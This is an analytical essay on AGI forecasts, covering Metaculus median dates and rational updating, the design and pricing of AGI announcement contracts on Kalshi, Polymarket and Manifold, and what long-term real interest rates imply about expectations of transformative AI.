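This movement is far too small to show that the crowd is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69 by the time the answer is known, and their numerical work suggests that the true cut-off is about 1.31. The movement across the five readings adds up to about a thirtieth of that. Daily data would probably show more, since five snapshots miss any swings in between, but it would have to show vastly more to reach the cut-off. Augenblick and Rabin also describe a more practical version of the test that averages over many questions, which they recommend only when the total movement is at least 3.

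The fall from 2057 to 2031 was much larger, but it is no easier to judge. Suppose that the crowd put the chance of general AI arriving by October 2031 at 15% in 2022 and at 50% a year later. A rational forecaster at 15% can have at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, since otherwise the average of the later probabilities would be above 15%. So the jump would have been somewhat surprising, but well within what can happen to a rational forecaster.

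Swings in the forecast date alone can't be used to judge whether forecasters are updating rationally. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be quite normal for a rational forecaster facing the right kind of news. Probabilities, unlike dates, must stay between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large.

However, there is some reason to expect too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement once very rapid fluctuations were removed. A Metaculus median falls somewhere in between, because combining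 many forecasts cancels some individual overreaction but turnover among the forecasters adds movement.

### Why a median recedes when nothing happens

The rule against predictable drift applies to probabilities, so a median date can drift predictably without breaking it. On the weak question, a steady 30% chance of resolution each year would keep the median about two years away for as long as the question stayed open. More generally, suppose the hazard, the rate at which an event happens given that it has not happened yet, is a constant h per year. The chance that the event has not happened after t years is then e^(−ht), which falls to one half at the median wait of t = ln(2)/h, or about 0.69/h.

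At a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, the median is always 6.9 years away. A forecaster who believed this would give a median of late 2031 at the start of 2025 and late 2032 a year later.

Over the same period, their probability for a fixed date falls. At the start of 2025 they give a 63% chance of arrival by the start of 2035, and after a year without the event this drops to 59%. But the forecaster also had about a 10% chance of seeing the event that year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two outcomes still average 63%, so the drop is not predictable drift. Augenblick and Rabin give the reverse example, in which a politician wins an election only by avoiding a gaffe until polling day. Each day without a gaffe raises the politician's chances slightly, and a gaffe would reduce them to zero.

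Hazards need not be constant. The median is the date by which the hazard, added up from today, reaches ln(2). As time passes, the hazard for the elapsed period drops out of the sum, and the median must move later to replace it. The median date therefore moves later at a rate equal to today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. Someone who thinks AGI will probably either come soon or take a long time has a high hazard now and a low one later, so their median can move later by more than a year per year.

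This gives a rough way to check how much of the slip in 2025 happened just because time passed. In early 2025, the crowd's median was April 2030 and its 75% date was April 2038. Suppose, generously, that it gave a 10% chance of general AI arriving by the end of October 2025. Once that hadn't happened, the new median would be the date where the old curve reached 55%, which is the 10% ruled out plus half of the remaining 90%. On a straight line between the two old dates, that point is in late 2031. Anthony records a median of June 2033, so the passage of time explains at most about half of the slip. The rest must have come from changed opinions or a change in who was forecasting.

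The same reasoning makes the later reversal more impressive. Without news, the median should have moved later between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, but it moved more than two and a half years earlier. Even an unchanged median reflects some change of view. The date in late 2024 was only three months later than the one in 2023, although more than a year had passed.

### From AGI to superintelligence

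Metaculus has several companion questions about what follows weak AGI. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long after a system passes the four weak-AGI tests the first superintelligent AI will appear. An AI counts as superintelligent here if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, if necessary by designing other systems, including robots.

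The 28-month median from the second half of 2026 came from 357 forecasters, and summarizing it as "about two years" omits the wide spread of the forecast. The interquartile range was about 8 to 117 months, so the crowd gave superintelligence a one-in-four chance of arriving in less than nine months and a one-in-four chance of taking nearly ten years or more. In November 2024, casens's question had 11% of the probability beyond fifty years.

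The median also fits poorly with the dates for weak and general AI. A superintelligent system, as defined here, could surely build a model car and pass the other general AI tests, so it should not arrive before general AI. The wait from weak AGI to superintelligence should therefore be at least as long as the wait from weak AGI to general AI. Christopher King, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, pointed out that the medians suggest a shorter wait for superintelligence than for general AI, and they have done so ever since.

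| Date of readings | Months between the weak and general AI medians | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about 95 | 43 |
| Late 2024 | 51 | 42 |
| Late October 2025 | 68 | 33 |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 | 28 |

This mismatch is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median gap between the dates. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Weak and general AI arrive in 2027 and 2034 in the first, in 2028 and 2030 in the second, and in 2036 and 2038 in the third. The median dates are 2028 and 2034, six years apart, but the median wait is only two years. The two groups of forecasters also differ, as about five times as many people answered the general AI question. Still, the mismatch in 2023 was large enough that many people had probably not compared their answers.

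### The world economy after AGI

Metaculus's *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about futures in which AGI does not wipe out humanity. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. Growth has been around 3% in recent decades. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 7.4% it doubles in under ten. The median forecast for the share of the US population in work was 40%, compared with about 60% in the mid-2020s.

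Only 35 people had answered the growth question and 28 the employment question, so a few new forecasters could change either result. In mid-2025, when Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) had 32 forecasters, its median was 9.4% and its 75th percentile was 23.3%, twice as high as a year later. The question is also due to close at the start of 2036, so unless Metaculus extends it, AGI has to arrive by about the start of 2031 for the answer to be known in time. The crowd gives that only about an even chance.

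A similar Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), asks when the world economy will first be 25% larger than in any earlier year. In July 2026, the median of 69 forecasters was 3.35 years after AGI. Growth of 25% in a single year that soon after AGI is hard to reconcile with growth of 7.4% at the five-year mark. A short boom could be followed by a sharp slowdown, but probably few forecasters had that in mind.

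Metaculus's forecasts conflicted again in the autumn of 2024. The site put the first year of 30% growth in 2051, about two decades after its median for general AI, and gave only a 34% chance that world output would double within any four-year period before 2050. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, yet the median on the question about 25% growth was then 3.4 years after AGI. Some of the difference may come from what forecasters on each question took AGI to mean, but most of it probably comes from small groups answering separately. Forecasters on a polling site earn nothing by finding and correcting such conflicts.

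The series includes a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, to which 168 forecasters gave a median probability of 1%. The site, like a market, can't reward anyone for a correct "yes", and the growth forecasts deliberately exclude extinction. Together, these questions cover what the crowd expects life after AGI to be like if things go reasonably well.

### Is this a date for the singularity?

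None of the four tests in the general AI question measures self-improvement, so a system could pass them all and then improve no faster than AI does now. The question's forecasters seem to allow for this, given how much probability they place on a long wait for superintelligence.

The growth forecasts also fall short of a singularity. Growth of 7.4% with 40% of Americans working would be an enormous change and might well count as transformative AI. But China's economy grew faster than that for decades, and economists could still measure and model it. In mid-2025, the forecasters gave only a 2.5% probability to world growth above 100% a year, which is roughly the closest outcome in that question to a singularity in Vinge's sense.

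A singularity could also come before the general AI date. The intelligence explosion that Good described requires machines that can design better machines, and much of that work is writing software and running experiments on computers. An AI might become very good at this work while robots still struggled with small screws, so self-improvement could be well under way before any system could assemble the model Ferrari.

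## Betting on AGI: Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Prediction markets might be more accurate than Metaculus, mainly because traders can make money by correcting a mistaken price. Three sites host the best-known AGI contracts. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange that uses dollars, Polymarket uses a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, and Manifold uses play money called mana. The main contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out if a company announces that it has AGI, and nobody has to check whether the company is right.

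### What the contracts pay for

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays $1 if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing from Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, gives OpenAI as the only source for settling the contract. The rule doesn't define AGI. In April 2026, traders could choose a deadline at the end of 2026, 2027 or 2029.

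Kalshi also has a contract on any company announcing AGI, with a stricter rule about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. The rule is much less strict about who makes the announcement. A private company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or its business, so a start-up with a little press coverage could settle the contract with a press release.

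Polymarket has offered a contract on OpenAI for each year since 2024. According to Struct, a site that tracks trades, the 2025 contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI by the end of the year. The main source for settling the contract is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count.

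The market titles leave out much of this. Kalshi's title refers to OpenAI *achieving* AGI, but the contract is a bet on an announcement. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) followed the title's wording and reported the price as a 40% chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030.

A company can announce AGI without having it, so people with very different views about AI can agree on the same price. Suppose one reader thinks OpenAI has a 30% chance of building AGI before 2030, by the reader's own test. This reader puts the chance of an announcement at 80% if OpenAI succeeds and 30% if it fails, which gives an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45%. Another reader gives AGI a 50% chance and agrees on the 80%, but thinks OpenAI would make a false claim only 10% of the time. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, so both readers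 would think 45 cents a fair price.

### Prices and the money behind them

The late 2025 prices below come from The Information, and the January 2026 prices come from TechBullion. Solflare listed Kalshi's prices for early April and June. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded Polymarket's prices for May and June. The oldest price comes from a trader's comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* market.

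| Date | OpenAI announces before 2027 | OpenAI announces before 2030 | Any company announces before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 or earlier | | 65% (Kalshi) | |
| Late 2025 | 11% to 15% (both sites) | | |
| January 2026 | 9% (Polymarket) | 40% (Kalshi) | |
| Early April 2026 | 15% (Kalshi) | 44% (Kalshi) | |
| About 20 April 2026 | | 54 to 62 cents (Kalshi) | |
| May 2026 | 14% (Polymarket) | | |
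| June 2026 | 12% (Polymarket) | | 71% (Kalshi) |

The entry for 20 April gives two quotes, since a trader could sell the contract at 54 cents or buy it at 62. The fair price implied by the market was somewhere in between.

Kalshi's "before 2030" price fell during 2025 and rose again in 2026, much as Metaculus's general AI date moved later and then earlier. But it is risky to draw conclusions from the rise from 44 cents to at least 54 within a few weeks. Open interest, the value of contracts not yet settled, was about $1,474, so one trader with a few hundred dollars could have caused the whole rise.

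The "before 2027" price hardly changed between late 2025 and June 2026, although the deadline came much closer. In late 2025 it implied a 13% chance over thirteen months, or about 12% a year. In June it implied a 12% chance over the remaining seven months, or about 20% a year. If the prices reflect traders' beliefs, traders came to think an announcement was more likely in any given month.

The June prices for "any company" were 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, these prices imply a 19% chance (7 in 36) that one will do so that year. The same calculation for 2030 gives 7% (2 in 29). Perhaps traders believed that companies would either announce AGI soon or lose interest in the term. It seems at least as likely that hardly anyone had tried to work out a sensible price for the "before 2031" contract.

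People have traded less on these contracts each year. Polymarket's 2024 contract had a total volume of $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, and the 2025 contract had a volume of $358,000 and 1,000 traders, according to Struct. The 2026 contract had reached $78,000 by early June of that year. These figures make the market look larger than it is, because volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands.

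This happened while prediction markets as a whole were booming. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts their monthly volume in the billions of dollars but notes that sport accounts for 81% of Kalshi's and 37% of Polymarket's. Traders will also bet on AI when they can collect soon. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025.

### Would OpenAI use the word?

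Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in when OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Under the terms they agreed in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel verified that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, but if it did so too early, the panel might publicly reject the claim and OpenAI might end up in a dispute with its largest partner.

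Traders took such terms into account. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader argued that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Someone bet 500 mana on "no", which pushed the price from 23% to 15%. Another trader replied that OpenAI only had to claim that it had achieved AGI. It was sensible for traders to debate the contract's terms, but outsiders can learn very little about progress in AI from that debate.

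In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) compared the two statements and took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

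The change could push the price either way. OpenAI no longer saves money by declaring AGI, but doing so also no longer starts a legal process, so the company can use the word more freely in marketing. Traders in these contracts therefore had a reason to update in April that forecasters following only the technology did not.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* was to resolve "yes" if OpenAI stated on release that the model had achieved AGI, and statements from key executives counted. The market stood at 9% in July 2025 and resolved "no" on 8 August. The July forecast has a good Brier score of 0.008, but only 16 people had traded by the end. The market would also have resolved "no" if OpenAI had built AGI but had not said so.

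GPT-6 Astra was a much harder case. When it was released, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials did not claim it had reached AGI.

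Three similar contracts could have resolved differently on the remarks by OpenAI's president. On a natural reading of Kalshi's rules, the remarks don't count, since OpenAI itself had announced nothing of the kind. Polymarket's rule is harder to apply. The president is surely an official representative, and he was speaking at an official briefing, but a personal belief is a strange sort of announcement. The GPT-5 question's rule accepted statements from executives, so a question about Astra with the same rule might well have resolved "yes".

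Four days after the release, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised the odds on an announcement before 2027, which suggests Polymarket had not treated Brockman's remark as decisive.

OpenAI has reasons not to formally claim that it has reached AGI. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests longer workflows. Critics would quickly have compared those scores with the charter's definition. OpenAI's chief scientist was also calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and announcing AGI would fit poorly with that message.

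Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip supplier Nvidia, has now declared three times that AGI is here, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that test in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang's declaration probably doesn't settle the "any company" contract, because the rule requires a company to claim that it has achieved AGI itself, and Huang credited OpenAI.

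In cases like these, an approved Polymarket user proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. The outcome stands if nobody challenges it in time, and a persistent dispute goes to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. ClearMarket classes the AGI contract as having several sources and no rule for settling conflicts between them, which is a weakness when the press reports a claim that the company's documents omit.

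Traders have disputed the outcomes of much simpler events than AGI. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" in the Super Bowl halftime show, which millions of people had watched. At least one Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator, and Polymarket users were also angry. *Mantic Monday* argues that the sites have handled disputed outcomes about as well as possible. That may be true, but a trader pricing an AGI contract still has to guess how the referees will interpret a statement that nobody has made yet.

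### Manifold's dates for AGI

Manifold's main market, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, regardless of any announcement. The market is modeled on a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Manifold displays the forecast as a large clock on its AI page. About 1,100 people have traded 1.1 million mana in the market.

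The clock's expected year moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026, while AI improved a great deal over the same period.

In March, one trader said they were selling because the market is "fundamentally flawed". Somebody has to run the test, and somebody has to build a leading model that will lie convincingly about being human, which AI companies train their models not to do. The market price would then be a forecast of when people will stage an unusual and expensive contest, much as Metaculus's weak AGI question became partly a forecast of interest in an old Atari game.

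The displayed year is also a mean, while Metaculus shows a median. The market counts any year after 2049 as 2049, so a mean that rounds to 2046 is at most 3.5 years below the maximum. Each percentage point of probability on 2030 or earlier lowers the mean by at least 0.19 years from that maximum, so traders cannot have put more than about 18% on those years. By the same reasoning, the median must have been 2042 or later.

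In another Manifold series, the median and mean dates for AGI are several years apart, and a journalist could honestly report either as Manifold's forecast. The series has a separate yes-or-no market for each deadline. In April 2025, these markets gave AGI a 34% chance of arriving before 2028, 52% before 2029, 61% before 2030 and 90% before 2048. The median is therefore late 2028, while the mean is 2032 if the remaining 10% is counted as 2049.

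The series defines AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much like a person. When a trader asked whether this meant an average person or an expert, the market's creator said they were still looking for criteria, and later deleted their account. A moderator asked traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* whether the abandoned markets should copy the Turing-test market. In November 2025, the moderators instead tied them to another market on the year of AGI, which somewhat changed the question that people had bet on in 2024. If that market resolves "no" for a given year and every earlier one, the matching market in this series also resolves "no", but after a "yes" the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

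### The return on a distant bet

The Kalshi quotes from April 2026 show why a trader might leave a mistaken price alone. The "before 2030" contract had 1,351 days left, or 3.7 years. Suppose a trader believed the true chance was 50%. Selling "yes" at 54 cents is the same as buying "no" at 46, and that "no" contract is worth 50 cents on average when it pays. The expected annual return is

(50 / 46)^(1/3.7) − 1 ≈ 2.3%.

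A savings account paying 4% would do better, with no risk. To get the 2.3%, the trader has to accept an even chance of losing the whole stake.

More generally, let d be today's value of a dollar paid at the deadline. At 4% a year for 3.7 years, d is about 0.865. A trader who gives the event probability p will buy "yes" only below dp, and "no" only if the "yes" price is above 1 − d(1 − p). For p = 50%, those limits are 43 and 57 cents. The bid of 54 cents was between them, so this trader had no reason to accept it.

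The band is lopsided for unlikely events. If everyone agrees that the chance is 5%, the price can be anywhere from 4 to 18 cents. The middle of the band is 0.5 + d(p − 0.5), which is always closer to 50% than the true probability is. Prices on events that resolve far in the future therefore tend to overstate low probabilities and understate high ones.

Kalshi does pay interest, which changes the sum considerably. It introduced a variable rate in late 2024, initially about 4% a year, that covers the value of open positions as well as idle cash. If that rate matches what the trader could earn elsewhere, the money is no longer idle and the band closes. The 2.3% then comes on top of the interest, for a total of a little over 6% a year. (Polymarket has paid something similar on selected long-running contracts.)

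However, traders who earn interest still pay fees. Kalshi usually charges 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract, which is about 1.7 cents here, or nearly half of the expected 4-cent profit. The fee lowers the expected return above interest to about 1.3% a year. A trader who bought 500 "no" contracts for $230 would expect to make about $11 after fees by 2030, which is too little to justify an afternoon's work for someone capable of forming a careful view on AGI.

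Defenders of prediction markets reply that traders don't have to wait for the deadline. If the price moves to 50 cents within a year, the trader can sell at a profit then. Traders in most financial markets handle distant events this way, and it works when there are plenty of buyers. But with "yes" quoted at 54 and 62 cents, a trader who pays 46 cents for "no" can sell it for only 38. The "yes" price has to fall by 8 cents before the trader can sell without a loss, and someone has to be willing to buy.

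Some mispricings survive even when traders could correct them without risk. In April 2025, Manifold's series gave AGI a 79% chance of arriving before 2038 and a 78% chance of arriving before 2039. The second probability can't be lower, because AGI that arrives before 2038 also arrives before 2039. A trader could buy "no" on the first at 21 and "yes" on the second at 78, which costs 99 mana and pays at least 100. The guaranteed profit is about 1%, and it might take thirteen years to arrive.

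### What the winnings would be worth

The extinction problem, that no market can pay a trader who is dead, is one case of something more general. Traders care about what their winnings will buy and how much they will need them. Suppose an extra dollar is worth v times as much to a trader in a world with AGI as in one without it. Buying "yes" at price c then gains (1 − c)v if AGI arrives and loses c if it doesn't. The trader breaks even at

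c = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the deadline of a contract that pays $1 if it does. The trader's break-even price is 50 cents if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not AGI arrives. The price drops to 33 cents if AGI would make everybody so rich that an extra dollar matters half as much, and to zero if AGI is certain to kill everyone before the contract pays.

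Market prices can also overstate the chance of AGI. A translator who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and expects it to end translation as a job, might value money twice as much in that world. That translator would pay up to 67 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then, as insurance. The size and direction of the error depend on who trades and what they fear. Economists face the same difficulty when they infer AI forecasts from bond yields.

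This payout problem is smaller for announcement contracts than people often suppose. Winners could be paid within days of OpenAI announcing AGI, long before the technology made anyone extremely rich or killed anyone. If the announcement is mostly marketing, a dollar will also buy about as much as it did before. The loose criteria of these contracts therefore make them easier to price, though they also make them a poor measure of AGI. The payout problem would be much worse for a contract on extinction, or on world output ten years after AGI.

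### Thin trading, insiders and manipulation

In May 2026, Orrery recorded $10 of trading in a day on Polymarket's "before 2027" contract. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists individual trades from the same month, most of them very small. Within about an hour, "yes" traded at 10.6, 11 and 12 cents. The difference between a 10.6% and a 12% chance would be newsworthy in a large market, but here each trade was worth less than $2.

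This makes the price cheap to distort. Someone who wanted a headline about imminent AGI, perhaps because they owned AI shares, could buy "yes" and quote the resulting price. The standard reply is that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. Pushing the price too high makes "no" a bargain, so manipulation should attract those traders and might even improve accuracy.

In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how well this works by making random trades in 817 Manifold markets and tracking the prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. A contract on AGI in 2030 usually has few traders, and outside sources such as Metaculus forecast different events. The reply about free money is probably right for a presidential election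 but much weaker for AGI contracts.

These contracts are vulnerable to insider trading because OpenAI's executives know better than anyone whether the company will announce AGI, and they can also cause it to do so. Kalshi's rules for the "any company" contract bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, as well as employees of the organisations that serve as sources. The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop staff from betting with confidential knowledge. At current trading volumes, an executive would risk their career for a few hundred dollars, so outright fraud is unlikely.

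*Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want an accurate price. This is right for contracts that resolve on a company's announcement, but insiders only make the price a better forecast of that announcement. Researchers who know what a model can do have little reason to trade unless they also know whether the company will call it AGI.

Outsiders can't easily tell an informed trader from a manipulator. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a 2023 play-money market on the release of a statement about extinction risk from AI. One trader kept buying "yes" while others pushed the price back down. Then the market's creator started buying "yes" too, and the two placed larger and larger orders. Some traders suspected inside knowledge. Others feared that the creator, who had never run a market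 before, planned to resolve it falsely for profit. Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution, so that people could bet on what they believed. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had asked Manifold to delete the market. The statement did appear, so the price that had looked suspicious was accurate.

### How accurate are distant prices?

Manifold describes itself as very well calibrated, with forecasts within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. Most of the markets behind that figure closed within weeks or months, and a site could do well on them but still forecast poorly on questions about 2040.

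In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) predicted that slow payouts would leave prices for distant events too close to 50%, for roughly the reason behind the band above. They tested this on a large set of real transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated when a contract was close to expiring, but for events further away, likely outcomes were underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced. Only traders willing to accept a low return could have profited from correcting these prices.

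Taken at face value, this suggests that a distant price of 10% is probably too high and one of 80% too low. A price near 50% on a distant contract also carries little information, since it can result from neglect as easily as from careful trading. Interest on positions should reduce the bias, and Page and Clemen's data come from before Kalshi existed. But AGI contracts with several years to run have no track record yet. The announcement contracts for 2024 and 2025 expired without an announcement, and two correct "no" answers from the same company in consecutive years are a very small sample.

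*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared a play-money market with a cash market on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. This surprised people who expected cash to make traders much more careful. Reputation and competitiveness seem to be enough motivation, at least for widely studied games that are settled soon.

The main benefit of play money is that it makes questions easier to create. Anyone on Manifold can open a market on the year AGI will arrive, using whatever test for AGI they like, without persuading a regulator or an exchange that enough people will trade it. Traders also don't give up interest on savings, because they can't withdraw mana, Manifold's play money, as AI Impacts notes.

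But traders still can't use mana tied up in a 2040 market to bet on next week's election, and short-term bets are how people climb the rankings. Manifold has at times lent traders part of their stake back to ease this, but the impossible pair of prices for 2038 and 2039 suggests that the problem remains. Mana, like dollars, is also useless to a trader who has died, and a correct forecast for 2045 is worth little if the site has closed by then. The deleted account is a smaller example of the same risk, since the person who was supposed to judge the outcome left within a couple of years.

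## Bond yields read as a forecast of transformative AI

AGI contracts attract so little money that traders have little reason to correct their prices, whereas investors hold trillions of dollars in government bonds, some with terms of thirty years or more. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the yields on these bonds contain a forecast of transformative AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them soon have little reason to save, so if many investors expected this, governments would have to pay more interest to borrow. Long-term rates were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was probably decades away or they were badly mistaken.

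The argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. They are easiest to observe in the yields of inflation-linked bonds, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices.

### From saving to interest rates

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. The money will be less useful to them next year for several reasons:

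- People are impatient, and value spending next year slightly less than spending now. Call this time preference ρ, perhaps 1% a year.
- They might die before they can spend it. Call the yearly risk δ.
- If they will be richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to them. The reduction is about θg, where g is the growth of their consumption and θ is their aversion to uneven consumption. With θ = 1, someone who becomes 2% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less.

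Lending is worthwhile only if the interest makes up for all of this. For small values, the real interest rate r at which people are willing to lend is therefore

r = ρ + δ + θg.

If the rate were lower, people would rather spend or borrow than lend, and the shortage of savings would push the rate back up. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, and usually count the risk of death as part of time preference.

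With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 2% with an 8% yearly risk of extinction also gives 11%, so one can't tell from the rate alone whether investors expect abundance or disaster. The effect of growth on the rate depends heavily on θ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a usual range of values that corresponds to a θ between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add between 4 and 40 percentage points to the real rate.

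Bonds of different lengths could also show when investors expect the change. A long bond's yield is roughly the average of the yearly interest rates over its life. The yields below assume everyone is certain that growth will jump from 2% to 10% on a given date and stay there.

| Bond repays after | No jump | Jump in 5 years | Jump in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 years | 3% | 7% | 3% |
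| 15 years | 3% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 20 years | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| 30 years | 3% | 9.7% | 8.3% |

In the last column, yields start to rise just after the ten-year bond, which dates the jump.

Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. If investors saw only a 50% chance of the jump in ten years, the 30-year yield would be 4.7%, below the midpoint of 5.7%. A safe bond is worth more if growth stays slow, because people then need the money more, so that outcome has more weight in the bond's price. Uncertainty about the date would also make the kink less sharp.

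### What long-term rates have been

The American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers who held it to maturity were certain to lose purchasing power.

Chow and colleagues compared these rates with a simple model, in which they varied the timing of transformative AI. In the main version, it has a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, based on estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that economic growth jumps to 30% a year.

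| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about +3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

Real rates in their data never went above 5%, so the last two rows are hard to reconcile with what investors were paying. The model is much less useful for judging moderate forecasts, because even without AI it gives a rate of 2.8%, which was 1.2 points too high at the time. That error is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

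The 30-year real rate has since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. The increase since the end of 2022 is about what the model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but it could easily have other causes. Halperin still thinks rates rule out a widespread belief in 30% growth soon, but concedes that 5% growth would be hard to detect.

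Bond investors seem more sceptical than the Metaculus crowd, whose median date for general AI (AGI) is in November 2030, but much of the apparent gap comes from assuming that AGI brings explosive growth. Metaculus's median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, not 30%. With θ = 1, a certain and permanent rise in growth from 3% to 7.4% at the end of 2035 would add about 3 percentage points to a 30-year yield in late 2026, and an uncertain rise would add less.

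### Do real rates follow growth?

The rule is standard economics, but earlier studies often found only a weak link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought this was because most researchers had measured real rates poorly, by subtracting a crude inflation estimate from ordinary yields, so they used inflation-linked bonds instead. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years, and over 15 and 20 years in the two countries with long enough records. These periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points.

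The 2023 paper also compares real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Expected growth explained 21% to 27% of the variation in those rates. In a larger sample, with real rates calculated from ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, rates were 0.19 points higher and expected growth explained only about 1% of the variation.

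The link therefore seems real, but most movements in interest rates have other causes. The evidence also comes from ordinary changes in growth, so applying it to 30% growth is a huge extrapolation. Chow and colleagues reply that a change that large should outweigh the other influences on rates. This is reasonable for 30% growth but much less so for 5%.

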